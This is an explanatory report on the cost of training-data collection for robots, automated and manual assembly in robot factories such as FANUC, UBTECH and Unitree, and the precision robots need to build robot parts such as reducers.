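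A model trained only on these recordings can do only one task, so companies now pretrain a large model on much broader data first. Google popularised the approach in July 2023 with RT-2, which it built by taking a model already trained on text and images and training it to produce robot movements. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, researchers asked the robot to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, and it did, although she appeared only in the model's internet data and not in its robot data.

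The last step is tuning, which trains the pretrained model further on demonstrations of the particular task. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models trained for single tasks, across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks.

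Pretraining on internet data teaches a robot what things are but much less about how to move them. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) from the internet, and Construction Physics points out that no comparable public stock of robot data exists. Robot companies therefore have to pay people to produce that data.

### What an hour of demonstrations costs

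An hour of an operator's work yields much less than an hour of usable data. In *SUN*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had people steer a simulated robot arm through nine tasks, and each hour of work produced about 23 minutes of successful demonstrations.

The table uses that ratio to estimate the cost of data from a $50,000 robot that lasts three years and runs 2,000 hours a year. The lower wage is the US federal minimum, and the higher is the $30 an hour Holson used for a warehouse worker.

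| | Operator at $7.25 an hour | Operator at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour for one usable hour | $19 | $77 |
| Robot for one usable hour | $21 | $21 |
| Total for one usable hour | $40 | $99 |
| Total for nine usable hours | $360 | $890 |

Nine hours is a realistic amount. Physical Intelligence, a Californian company that develops models for robots, reported using less than that for most of its attempts at the Robot Olympics, Holson's set of household challenges such as turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. The real cost would be higher than in the table, because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, and engineers have to tune and test the model.

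Some companies record people instead of robots. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the San Francisco start-up Asimov pays workers to wear sensors on the job. It also runs a cleaning service whose cleaners wear sensors. The first three-hour visit is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour. If a cleaner costs Asimov $30 an hour, each hour of data costs it $30 on the first visit and, after subtracting the customer's fee, at most $20 on later ones. These recordings are cheaper than teleoperation, but the company still has to translate a person's movements into a robot's.

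The Chinese robot maker AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai, where operators steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. Such spending goes mainly towards broad data that many tasks can share. A company that spends $20 million on pretraining adds $20,000 to the cost of each robot if it sells 1,000, but $200 if it sells 100,000.

### Demonstrations without a person

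Wang and colleagues also tried to replace the operator with software. Their nine tasks included pressing an emergency stop, stacking three cubes, opening a drawer and hanging a cup by its handle. The software learned each task in five steps.

1. It built a simulated scene from videos of the objects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then wrote a program that divided the task into stages. To open a drawer, for example, the gripper has to line up with the handle, reach it, grip it and pull it a set distance.
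2. A conventional controller, which calculates each movement as it goes, tried out the program in the simulator. A separate check, fixed in advance, tested whether the drawer had really opened. If it had not, the language model received a diagnosis and repaired the program. Of 45 programs, 29 passed immediately, and repairs rescued 14 of the other 16.
3. A neural network learned to imitate the controller's successful runs, because the controller was too slow to produce demonstrations in bulk. The network succeeded in about 25% of attempts.
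4. The network then practised by trial and error, making small corrections to its movements. That raised its success rate to 82%, close to the controller's 84%.
5. The improved network repeated the task many times in simulation, and the software kept the successful runs as demonstrations.

Computing for the training cost an average of $6.95 a task, with a range of $2.47 to $13.02, at a rental price of $0.51 an hour for a graphics processor. The network then produced about 247 minutes of successful demonstrations an hour, 10.6 times as much as a person. The number of demonstrations at which the two methods cost the same is:

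n = F ÷ (h − m)

Here F is the cost of training the network, h is the cost of one human demonstration and m is the cost of one automatic demonstration. At the minimum wage, the results imply that h was about 21 cents and m about a twentieth of a cent, so n is about 32. Wang and colleagues calculated the break-even point separately for each task and got 16 to 57 demonstrations, with a mean of 35. Automatic collection needed an average of 513 demonstrations to match human collection on time, because training took more than 13 hours before the first automatic demonstration.

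The low wage reduces the estimated cost of a human operator. If the operator earned $30 an hour, the software would break even after about eight demonstrations. Even at the minimum wage, nine hours of successful demonstrations would cost about $170 by hand, compared with about $8 by software, including training.

However, the $6.95 covers only graphics processors, on scenes that were ready to use. It excludes the language model's fees and the time people spent preparing the system. The automatic demonstrations were smoother than the human ones and took about a third as long, but Wang and colleagues did not test how well models learn from the human ones. They compared training results only with data from four other generators. With 500 demonstrations per task, models trained on the automatic data succeeded in 46% of simulated attempts, compared with 22% for the best rival generator.

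The results on physical robots were worse. Models trained on 1,000 automatic demonstrations per task succeeded in 34% of 106 attempts across six of the tasks. They had no real-world practice, so some of the skill must have carried over from simulation, but no factory would accept a robot that fails two times in three. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, compares robots trained in simulation to a blindfolded gymnast, who performs a practised routine well until something unexpected gets in the way. Making a skill work in the real world still costs money, even when simulated data is cheap.

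### How far more data improves a robot

The published results give only scattered points on the curve that relates data to performance.

| Task | Data for the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, Robot Olympics | under 9 hours for most tasks | about 52% on average |
| Google DeepMind, lacing a shoe, easy version | 2,000 demonstrations | 70% |
| Google DeepMind, lacing a shoe, messy version | 3,000 demonstrations | 40% |
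| Wang and colleagues, nine tasks in simulation | 500 automatic demonstrations each | 46% on average |

Teaching a robot to handle variety seems to take more data than teaching it to repeat a task. In the shoe-lacing results, 50% more data did not make up for a messier starting position. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson regards reliability as the main obstacle and says that each step towards a more general skill seems to take about ten times as much data. If he is right, a skill that needs nine hours of data for one kitchen might need 90 for kitchens in general and 900 for a wider range of appliances. At $99 an hour, the cost would rise from about $900 to $9,000 and then $90,000.

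Holson also admits he underestimated what demonstrations could do. He expected the key and the peanut butter to need force sensors, but Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone, apparently by adding more demonstrations. That counts against Brooks's view that robots need touch data to become dexterous, although the success rate was only about 52%, and touch data could still improve it.

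Reliability matters even more for long jobs. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time finishes a ten-step job only 60% of the time. At 99% a step it finishes 90% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 99% of the time. In Rivière and Denain's interviews, roboticists put warehouse picking robots above 99%, but those robots do one simple task in a building designed around them.

Robots already in use could supply the extra data. One Californian robotics executive thinks a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather training data faster than YouTube gains videos. But much of that data would be repetitive, and repeated data seems to be worth less, judging by Asimov's prices. Also, most humanoids shipped this year are not doing ordinary work that they could record.

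*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models two firms whose robots become more productive as they gather data. If the firms pool their data, each learns from twice as much. How much this helps depends on whether the learning curve is still steep at that point, which Tong and Manea treat as an empirical question. Under Holson's tenfold rule, doubling the data would take both firms only about 30% of the way to the next step. In the model, competitors may also prefer to keep their data to themselves, because pooling makes every firm's robots more productive, which raises output and lowers prices.

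### Whether each new task gets cheaper

Pretraining should make later tasks cheaper to teach, because the model can already recognise objects, reach and grasp. Physical Intelligence's results are consistent with this, since a few hours of data were enough to get a start on tasks as different as turning a key and spreading peanut butter. TechRadar's *A robot just learned 1,000 tasks in a single day* describes a system that researchers say needed less than a minute and a half of teaching per task, on average.

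Software agents may also apply what they learn on one task to later ones. TechTalks describes ASPIRE, an AI system that writes and debugs robot programs. When it finds a fix, such as grasping an object near the edge of a table from a different angle, it saves the method for later tasks.

The SUN results are less encouraging. One of the nine tasks, opening a drawer and putting an object in it, combined skills from two of the others. Yet it was the only task for which the language model ever failed to produce a working program, which happened in two of five runs, even after repairs. The software trained a new network for each task, so it could not reuse what an earlier network had learned.

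Wang and colleagues also trained a single model, Physical Intelligence's pretrained π0.5, on the demonstrations for all nine tasks. It succeeded in 21% of attempts, while the best method that used ordinary camera images and a separate model for each task succeeded in 39%. Sharing one model across tasks thus lowered performance, at least with this amount of data.

None of these results shows that the hundredth task takes less work to teach than the tenth. Showing that would require a record of how many hours each successive task took to reach the same reliability on the same robot. The evidence supports the claim that a first rough version of a new skill now takes little work to teach, but a reliable version may still take many times more.

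### Language models at the controls

In late 2026 general-purpose language models began to offer a way to avoid demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, briefly led the RoboDojo robotics benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. A companion article, *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, looked at the benchmark's 42 tasks and found that Astra did very well on those that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with those that needed precision. Adding a few more precision tasks to the benchmark could have put another model on top.

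The research firm Artificial Analysis ran a broader test in November 2026, described in Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Nine language models each wrote code to steer a simulated Unitree G1 through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task, during which it could save instructions for itself. It then had to do the task in rooms with different layouts and lighting.

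GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Its overall score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, was 71. The next highest was 57.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed a total of five dishes. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the models pressed it between the palms because they could not use the fingers well.

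Other tests found that language models do worse at fine control. Anthropic found that language models moved objects far better when they directed a pretrained robot model than when they controlled the arm themselves. The two together did slightly worse than the robot model alone on tasks the robot model had already mastered, but the strongest language models helped on tasks it could not do.

Robocurve, a company that tests AI systems on robots, estimates that the ability of the leading language models to do real-world tasks through robots doubles every 54 days, according to DonanımHaber's *The Economist yazdı*. That rate implies more than a hundredfold improvement in a year, and is apparently the basis for the two-month figure in The Economist's editorial. The estimate covers general language models, not the specialised models that most robot makers use, although Robocurve expects the general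 models to overtake the specialised ones soon.

A success rate cannot double for long, because one that starts at 12% would reach 96% after three doublings, or less than six months. Robocurve must therefore be measuring something without an upper limit, perhaps the difficulty or length of the tasks. The trend is also very new, and Robocurve has a business interest in becoming the standard measure. According to its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, a first pilot scored a leading model on a real robot, and models that look strong in simulation can do much worse in reality.

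This method is still expensive. In Robocurve's experiments, Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used $164 of AI processing per attempt. Robocurve then let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, without changing the model. It succeeded in all ten attempts, took a median of four minutes and used $12.72 of AI processing per attempt.

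That is still about $190 an hour, nineteen times Todd's starting estimate of $10 an hour for the AI that controls a robot. If the price falls 13-fold a year, as the price of reaching a fixed score on other tests has, it would take about 14 months to reach $10. Until then, language models suit jobs that come up rarely. At $12.72 an attempt, a firm could make about 70 attempts at standing bottles up for the $890 that nine hours of demonstrations might cost. After the demonstrations, though, a trained model costs little to run. Astra also pauses for seconds between movements and is too big to run on the robot, so some researchers expect robots to keep a small local model even if a language model plans the work.

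### Whether skills transfer to new places

Rivière and Denain concluded in February 2026 that companies rarely demonstrated transfer, the ability to use a skill on new objects or in new places. Most robots in demonstrations had been tuned for one task in one setting. The main exceptions were folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never seen. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied new homes nearly as well as a model trained in those new homes.

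Two months later, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put robots' failure rate on household tasks at roughly 88%. Success at laundry and tidying was therefore far from typical.

The Artificial Analysis test is better evidence of transfer than most demonstrations because the models were tested in scenes they had not practised in. It weakens the February finding for navigation, planning and coarse handling, at least in simulation, but not for skilled use of the hands, where the same models failed almost completely. Robocurve's ten successes out of ten came from a physical robot, but a robot that succeeds 74% of the time would still get ten in a row in about one in twenty such tests.

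Google DeepMind's November 2026 announcement of Gemini Robotics 2.5 described a trial in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is stronger evidence of reliability than of transfer to new tasks, since the work on a production line is much the same each time. At that success rate, a robot packing 100 parts an hour would need help about four times an hour unless it could recover by itself.

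The lack of transfer matters less in factories than elsewhere. Rivière and Denain note that some factories and warehouses can do without transfer, because engineers can arrange the work around the robot. They see no such option on construction sites, where the surroundings change every day.

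## Who does the work in factories where robots make robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robot arms, has organized its factories around robots for more than forty years. Its arms help make the parts for new arms, so its history shows how much of that work people can hand over to robots. Several humanoid makers opened plants in 2026 where robots also do some of the work. Unitree says it shipped more humanoids than any other company in 2025, but it still assembles them mostly by hand.

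### FANUC's lines

FANUC first ran machine tools overnight with nobody present in 1980. By 2002 its robot cells could work unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days, according to FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). The limit seems to have changed little since. In January 2026 the trade magazine Industrial Automation India also put it at up to 30 days, with people doing the maintenance, programming and supervision. GE's *More robots more jobs* describes an open day in 2014, when FANUC had more than 2,700 robots in 20 factories. Visitors stopped to stare at a lone worker who seemed to be cleaning or lubricating a machine.

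The long unattended runs are in machining, where machine tools cut metal parts to shape. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how the company machines parts for its robot arms this way. Robots with cameras pick raw pieces out of a jumbled pile, using a magnet or a suction gripper. Driverless carts take the pieces to 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots that load and unload them. If a camera fails to find a part, the cell tries again instead of stopping, because even a brief stoppage at night would last until morning. A large robot then holds each part while a small one removes the rough edges, and a conveyor carries the finished parts to the robot factory next door. FANUC still finds it hard to automate inspecting parts by eye and checking screws.

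FANUC makes its motor parts in much the same way. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* reports that machines in the factory now do some of the set-up work too, such as changing the jaws that hold a part in a lathe.

FANUC calls its sheet metal plant fully automated, but the plant still had some staff after two decades. Robots have cut, bent, welded and painted the cabinets for FANUC's robot controllers there since 2000. The first building suffered from short stoppages and slow handling of parts. FANUC changed the layout and added robot vision in a second building in 2011, then built a third in 2016. When it renewed the first building in 2022, its goal was to run for long hours "with minimal staff", according to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*.

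The share of assembly done by robots varies more. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* says that robots do every step of assembling servo amplifiers, the units that power the motors, and much of the assembly of the motors themselves. For the factory that assembles whole arms, FANUC says that transport and testing are automatic but doesn't claim this for assembly. On some of its other large machines, workers fit heavy parts together with the help of collaborative robots, which are arms designed to work safely beside people.

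Production volume probably explains part of the difference. An arm with six joints needs six motors but only one final assembly, so a motor line repeats its work at least six times as often and recovers the cost of automation sooner. Motors and amplifiers are also compact, whereas an arm is heavy and has cables running through it.

New robot plants still create jobs. FANUC America (2026) plans to spend $90 million on a building in Michigan with room to make more robots, and expects it to add 225 jobs. Some of those jobs will be in engineering, so the total doesn't show how many people will assemble robots there.

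### What the new humanoid plants have and have not done

UBTECH opened a 14,000-square-metre factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), it has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year and turns one out every ten minutes. MixNews points out that ten minutes is the interval between finished robots. Each robot takes much longer to build, but many are on the line at once.

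The number of robots under construction equals the number finished per hour multiplied by the hours each one spends in the factory. UBTECH finishes six an hour, so if each robot spent 16 working hours in the factory, 96 would be under construction at any moment.

At one robot every ten minutes, building the planned 10,000 a year would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts, which is one shift on most working days. Running day and night at the same pace would produce more than 50,000 a year.

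UBTECH has sold far fewer than 10,000 of these machines. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the factory opened, less than a fifth of the planned rate. Even an established maker may run well below capacity. In 2021 FANUC was making about 8,000 arms a month and could have made 11,000, according to IFR's *FANUC produces 750000th robot*.

Leju Robotics has run a line in Foshan with its partner Dongfang Precision since late March 2026. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* (2026) reports that the line assembles one humanoid every 30 minutes in 24 stages, with 77 quality checks, and that its target is also 10,000 a year. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take 5,000 hours, or 20 hours a day for 250 days. If each stage takes 30 minutes, a robot spends about 12 hours on the line.

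Leju's target is also far above its sales. Its revenue in 2025 was 258 million yuan, and the average price of its Kuavo humanoid that year was 308,100 yuan, so it could have sold at most about 840 of them.

Evidence Engineering also estimates that each humanoid takes 40 to 60 hours of manual assembly. The estimate is rough because it has no clear source and Evidence Engineering relies heavily on a company that sells patent data. At 50 hours a robot, UBTECH would need about 300 people working at once to meet its planned pace, and Leju would need about 100.

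At the Liuzhou plant, two humanoid models from UBTECH's Cruzr range unload pallets and stack, load and carry goods alongside human staff. The assembly area has collaborative arms, driverless vehicles and workbenches that rotate 360 degrees, which let the plant switch between models more easily than a fixed line would. UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do by themselves.

The German company Agile Robots also uses robots to build robots in Munich, including its new humanoid, Agile ONE. People still do the hardest work there, such as assembling the hands and putting the finished robot together (Koetsier 2026, *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*). The company hopes to ship thousands of robots in 2026.

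### The work, stage by stage

The table compares the stages of robot-making across these factories. "Fixed automation" includes machine tools, conveyors and arms that engineers have set up for one job.

| Stage | Fixed automation | More adaptable robots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making parts | Most of the work at FANUC | Little so far | Inspection by eye, programming, repairs |
| Moving parts | Carts and conveyors at FANUC | Humanoids at UBTECH | Work beside the humanoids at UBTECH |
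| Fastening and fitting | Amplifiers and many motors at FANUC | AI-controlled arms at Yaskawa | Most assembly at Unitree, hands at Agile Robots |
| Wiring | Little | Early trials | Most of the work |
| Testing | Running tests at FANUC | Little so far | Inspection by eye |

Humanoids have a better record at moving parts than at any other stage. According to MixNews, BMW reported in June 2026 that Figure's humanoid had helped produce more than 30,000 cars at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, over ten months of 2025. The robot picked up metal parts and positioned them for welding. FANUC's arms and carts already do similar work, so the humanoid's main advantage is that it fits into a building laid out for people.

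Robots have quickly become better at driving screws. Yaskawa, another Japanese maker of industrial arms, uses AI-controlled robots to assemble more of the same kind at a factory that reached full operation in July 2026. According to Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026), they now succeed with more than 99.9% of screws, up from 99%, because they retry failed screws on their own.

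On a machine with 200 screws, that gain would raise the share of machines finished without a failure from 13% to 82%. A person would still have to deal with about one machine in five, unless the true success rate per screw is well above 99.9%.

Wiring remains mostly manual. Yazaki, a Japanese company that supplies car makers, opened a research centre for AI-controlled robots in 2026 partly because many of its products contain cables and other flexible parts that workers have to assemble by hand. A cable changes shape as a robot handles it, so the robot can't rely on where the cable was a moment ago. A humanoid's cables also have to pass through joints that bend. Takahito Saito, who runs Yazaki's innovation centre, says the company does not aim to replace its workers completely "at least at this stage" (News On Japan's *Yazaki Opens Physical AI Research Hub*).

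Yazaki is also recording the activity of skilled workers' arm muscles with wearable bands. The recordings could supply some of the force information that Brooks says video lacks, but they would not capture what the fingertips feel.

Better design can remove some of this work before it has to be automated. FANUC fitted wireless devices in its sheet metal plant to avoid trouble with cables. Figure has filed patents on a humanoid that would use seven basic actuator designs for its 42 joints, and on a body that omits one of the trunk joints. Using fewer kinds of parts reduces the number of different assembly jobs to automate, and omitting a joint removes the work of assembling it.

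### What automating assembly could save

Unitree's prospectus divides the company's production cost into materials, direct labour and overhead, which includes indirect costs such as equipment. The split covers all its products, including four-legged robots and parts it sells separately.

| Share of production cost | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 72.87% | 72.93% | 81.73% |
| Direct labour | 13.97% | 12.43% | 8.08% |
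| Overhead | 13.16% | 14.64% | 10.20% |

Unitree says it assembles both its robots and their main components mostly by hand, with a large number of outsourced workers. At the end of 2025 its machinery was worth 11.2 million yuan, or about $1.6 million, after depreciation. It spent nearly five times as much on direct labour that year. Unitree says it has so few machines because designs and manufacturing methods are still changing quickly and outside firms make many of its custom parts.

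Unitree's direct labour cost per robot sold fell from about 3,900 yuan in 2023 to about 1,900 in 2025. The fall overstates the gain in efficiency, because these averages include labour on separately sold parts and Unitree moved towards smaller four-legged robots in 2024. But the company also attributes part of the fall to standard procedures and more practised workers. Labour costs per robot can evidently fall a lot without replacing human assemblers, which reduces how much automation could save.

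An average Unitree humanoid cost 61,300 yuan to make in 2025. If direct labour made up 8.08% of that, it came to about 4,950 yuan ($690) per robot. Free assembly would then lower the production cost by at most 8%, and the average selling price by 3% if Unitree kept the same profit on each robot. The savings would probably be smaller, because Unitree says materials make up a larger share of the cost of its humanoids than of its other products.

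The accounts don't show how much outsourced labour falls under overhead. Even if direct labour and all overhead disappeared, the saving would be 18%, or about 11,200 yuan per humanoid. The actual saving would be smaller, because a factory full of robots would still have to pay for a building, electricity and the robots.

The figures can also be used to check the estimate of 40 to 60 hours of assembly. At an assumed cost of 40 yuan an hour for a Chinese factory worker, 4,950 yuan pays for about 120 hours. Unitree's labour includes making joints as well as final assembly, so the estimate is at least plausible.

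At $30 an hour, 50 hours of assembly would cost $1,500. If everything else cost the same as at Unitree, labour would be about 16% of the production cost, twice the Chinese share. Companies that build humanoids in the United States or Germany therefore have more to gain from automating assembly than their Chinese competitors do. The saving would narrow the gap in production cost, but neither side's robots would become very cheap.

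Low labour costs also limit how much a factory can justify spending on automation. Direct labour on all the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 cost at most 26 million yuan. If an automated line did half of that work and lasted two years before a redesign made it obsolete, it would save at most 26 million yuan, so it would have to cost less than that to buy, program and maintain. At ten times the sales, the limit would be 260 million. Hand assembly is a reasonable choice for a company that sells a few thousand humanoids and changes them often, but the same company might choose differently at 50,000.

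Robots that could quickly learn to build a new model would be easier to justify buying, because a redesign would no longer make them obsolete. UBTECH chose a flexible layout in the hope that robots will be able to do this. So far, its humanoids have taken over carrying, where they compete with cheap driverless carts. Final assembly would be harder for them to do, but more valuable.

### The labour inside the parts

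Part of the 82% that Unitree spends on materials goes to wages at the firms that make its bearings, magnets and circuit boards. Automating those firms as well would raise the possible saving.

A simple model shows by how much. Let l be the share of production cost that a company spends on direct labour, and m the share it spends on materials. Suppose that every supplier, and every supplier's supplier, has the same split and sells at cost. Labour's share of cost along the whole chain, s, is then the company's own labour plus the labour inside its materials:

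s = l + m·s, so s = l ÷ (1 − m)

With Unitree's 2025 figures, s is 0.0808 ÷ 0.1827, or about 44%. That is close to Forethought's very rough estimate that labour makes up half the cost of producing physical capital.

Suppliers sell above cost, so the table's last column assumes that every supplier earns a gross margin of about 37%, as the reducer maker Leaderdrive does, and keeps that margin when its costs fall.

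| Where robots replace direct labour | Saving if suppliers sell at cost | Saving if suppliers keep a 37% margin |
|---|---|---|
| The robot maker's own factory | 8% | 8% |
| Its direct suppliers as well | 15% | 12% |
| Their suppliers as well | 20% | 14% |
| The whole chain | 44% | 17% |

A 44% saving would cut the average Unitree humanoid's production cost to about 34,000 yuan ($4,700), and a 17% saving would cut it to about 51,000 yuan ($7,100). Either saving would be useful, but much smaller than the tenfold falls that RethinkX expects.

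The model is crude because real suppliers differ widely. A mine or a chip factory, for example, spends a much larger share of its money on equipment than Unitree does. The model also leaves out the labour that goes into equipment, rent and energy, so the 44% could be too low over a long enough period. Margins are just as uncertain. AI might replace some of the engineers and sales staff they pay for, and competition could force suppliers to pass on more of their savings than the last column shows.

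In the first column, automating the robot maker and two layers of its suppliers saves 20%, less than half of the total saving. The rest is spread thinly over many firms further up the supply chain, each of which would have to find automation worthwhile for its own products. For firms that mainly supply other industries, robot makers' orders would be a small part of the reason to automate.

Automated assembly may matter more for how many robots the world can make than for what each one costs. If each robot takes 50 hours to assemble, Musk's target of 20,000 Optimus robots a week would take about 26,000 full-time workers, which a large manufacturer could hire. Todd's billion robots a year would take 25 million workers. A shortage of assemblers could then hold back production, even though their wages are a small part of the price, unless assembly took far fewer hours by then or robots were doing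 the wiring and assembling the hands.

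## Whether robots can match human precision in making robots

Robots can take over wiring and the assembly of robot hands only if they can place small parts precisely. To make their own gearboxes, they also need machines that cut metal far more precisely than any robot arm can move. For generations, machines have cut gears more precisely than people can, but robots still fail to plug in some cables that a trained worker connects easily.

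### Repeatability and accuracy

Repeatability is how closely a robot returns to the same point. Accuracy is how closely it reaches a point specified by coordinates. An arm that always stops 2 mm to the left of its target, give or take 0.03 mm, has excellent repeatability and poor accuracy.

To measure repeatability, testers send the arm to one point many times and record where it stops with an outside instrument, such as a laser tracker. ISO 9283, the international standard for these tests, combines the results into one figure:

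RP = l + 3S

Here l is the average distance of the stopping points from their centre, and S is the standard deviation of those distances. In *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics* (2026), l was 6.26 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and S was 2.75, so RP was about 14.5 micrometres. The arm had warmed up for about five hours, and the researchers corrected for the remaining drift. An arm starting cold in an ordinary workshop would do worse, because its moving joints would heat the metal and make it expand.

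Manufacturers allow for harder conditions when they rate a robot's repeatability. The Mitsubishi Electric arm used in *ContactDP* (2026) is rated at 0.03 mm, which is typical of a small industrial arm. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) gives a repeatability of about 0.1 mm for collaborative arms with high gear ratios and 2.63 mm for a cheap two-armed research robot.

Comparable figures for humanoids are scarce. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) reports an ISO 9283 test of a Unitree G1 in which a separate controller kept the robot's lower body steady. A low-priced humanoid with light arms probably has a repeatability between 0.1 mm and a few millimetres, and balance adds to the error. If the robot sways by a tenth of a degree at the ankles, a hand one metre above the floor moves by 1.7 mm.

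Robots that travel to their work have larger positioning errors. In *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms*, Nabi Pour, Pierce and colleagues (2026) used a laser tracker to measure where commercial mobile robots stopped. The median error ranged from 8.2 mm for a wheeled KUKA platform to 63.5 mm for Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. A humanoid that walks to a workbench therefore has to locate the work by sight or touch when it arrives.

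*Transmission Error Compensation for Industrial Robots Using Fourier Series* (2026) explains that poor accuracy matters less when an arm only replays positions that a programmer has taught it. A program written in advance on a computer depends on accuracy, and standard arms are not accurate enough, so engineers still have to adjust the program beside the robot. The errors along the arm's path come mainly from the motors and gearboxes in its joints.

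Engineers can improve accuracy by measuring where the arm actually goes and correcting the controller's model of the arm. Calibration brought the average error of the warmed-up arm well below 60 micrometres. Humanoids also bend under load, so *Whole-Body Elasto-Geometrical Calibration of Wheeled Humanoid Robots Using a Shared-Waist Dual-Chain Model* (2026) measured each robot with empty hands and with 5 or 10 kg on each arm.

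### The precision that robot parts need

Reducers are the hardest mechanical parts of a robot to make. According to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, with tolerances measured in micrometres.

A joint needs such fine gears because the limb magnifies their errors. Suppose a gear with a radius of 25 mm turns a robot's shoulder, and one of its teeth is 7 micrometres out of place. While that tooth carries the load, the joint is off by about a sixtieth of a degree. A hand 700 mm away is then off by 28 times as much as the tooth, or about 0.2 mm. Real reducers share the load among several teeth, which averages out part of the error, but a robot has several joints between its body and its hand, and their errors can add up.

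The Mitsubishi arm's precision of 30 micrometres is about four times too coarse to place that tooth correctly. No ordinary robot arm could cut a good reducer if only its own motion guided the cutter.

Most assembly needs much less precision. The connectors in *ContactDP* have manufacturing tolerances of about 0.13 mm either way. On an electric-motor line in South Korea, workers thread cables into circuit-board holes with 0.3 to 0.6 mm to spare. An industrial arm is precise enough for both jobs if the hole's location is known.

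### How a robot makes parts more precise than its own movements

In FANUC's machining cells, robots load the metal and machine tools cut it. A machine tool holds the cutter and the part in a heavy, stiff frame and moves them along straight guides, whereas a robot arm is a chain of joints that each add error. When a robot puts a blank into a lathe, the lathe's jaws pull it to the centre, so the finished part is just as round even if the robot placed the blank half a millimetre off.

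In assembly, a fixture such as a tapered pin or shaped holder guides a part into position, so the toolmaker who made the fixture has already supplied the precision.

Measurement also lets a machine correct its first attempt at a part. If a probe finds that a shaft is still 8 micrometres too thick, the machine can remove the excess in another pass. Errors that repeat are especially easy to correct. A gearbox's errors are much the same on every turn, so engineers can describe them as a sum of regular waves, called a Fourier series, and have the controller subtract them.

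For assembly, force feedback often matters more than precise positioning. A robot can push a plug gently, sense the direction of resistance and slide the plug until it drops in. In *OV-PEAR* (2026), a robot arm that yields on contact inserted a USB plug every time, even after researchers had moved the plug up to 3 mm out of position and tilted it by up to 1 degree. In *ContactDP*, the industrial arm succeeded in 97.8% of insertions with force and touch sensors but only 58.7% with cameras alone. These results support Brooks's emphasis on touch, although the robots succeeded with simple sensors that fall far short of a human fingertip.

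### Why errors need not build up

If robots built the machines that built the next robots, each generation might copy the errors of the last and add its own. Whether errors grow depends on how much of the inherited error each generation removes:

next error = (1 − k) × current error + c

Here c is the new error that each generation adds, and k is the share of the old error that measurement and correction remove. If c is 3 micrometres, the error grows by 30 micrometres in ten generations without correction. If correction removes 90% of the old error each generation, the total settles at c ÷ k, or about 3.3 micrometres.

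Correction works only if the measurement does not depend on the machine that made the part. Laser interferometers meet this condition because they measure distance by counting wavelengths of light, which do not change from one generation of robots to the next. The instrument's error must also be smaller than the part's tolerance. The laser tracker that Nabi Pour and colleagues used is accurate to about 6 micrometres, which is enough to check a robot arm but not a gear with a tolerance of 5 micrometres. Temperature also matters at this scale, since a 100 mm steel part grows by about 1.2 micrometres for each degree of warming.

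Geometry can supply a reference as well. In the nineteenth century the British engineer Joseph Whitworth popularised a way of making flat plates without a flat plate to copy. Two plates can fit together perfectly and still be curved, if a bulge in one matches a hollow in the other. Whitworth's method uses three plates. If a, b and c are their heights above perfect flatness at a given spot, a close fit between every pair requires:

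a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0

Three plates that all fit one another must be flat, except for possible twists, which workers remove by turning the plates between fittings.

### Hand scraping

Workers still use a version of this method on some of the most precise machine tools. They coat a reference surface with a thin layer of dye, rub it against the machine's sliding surface and scrape off the spots that pick up dye, often removing only a few micrometres at a time. Grinding is quicker, but it leaves some of the grinder's own errors in the surface. A skilled worker can keep scraping until the dye shows the right contact pattern.

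Scraping requires judgement about where to cut next and how a heavy frame will settle once the builder bolts it together. The pressure on the blade largely controls the depth of the cut, so the arm does not need to be very accurate. Researchers have built experimental scraping robots, but human scrapers remain the standard at the top of the market.

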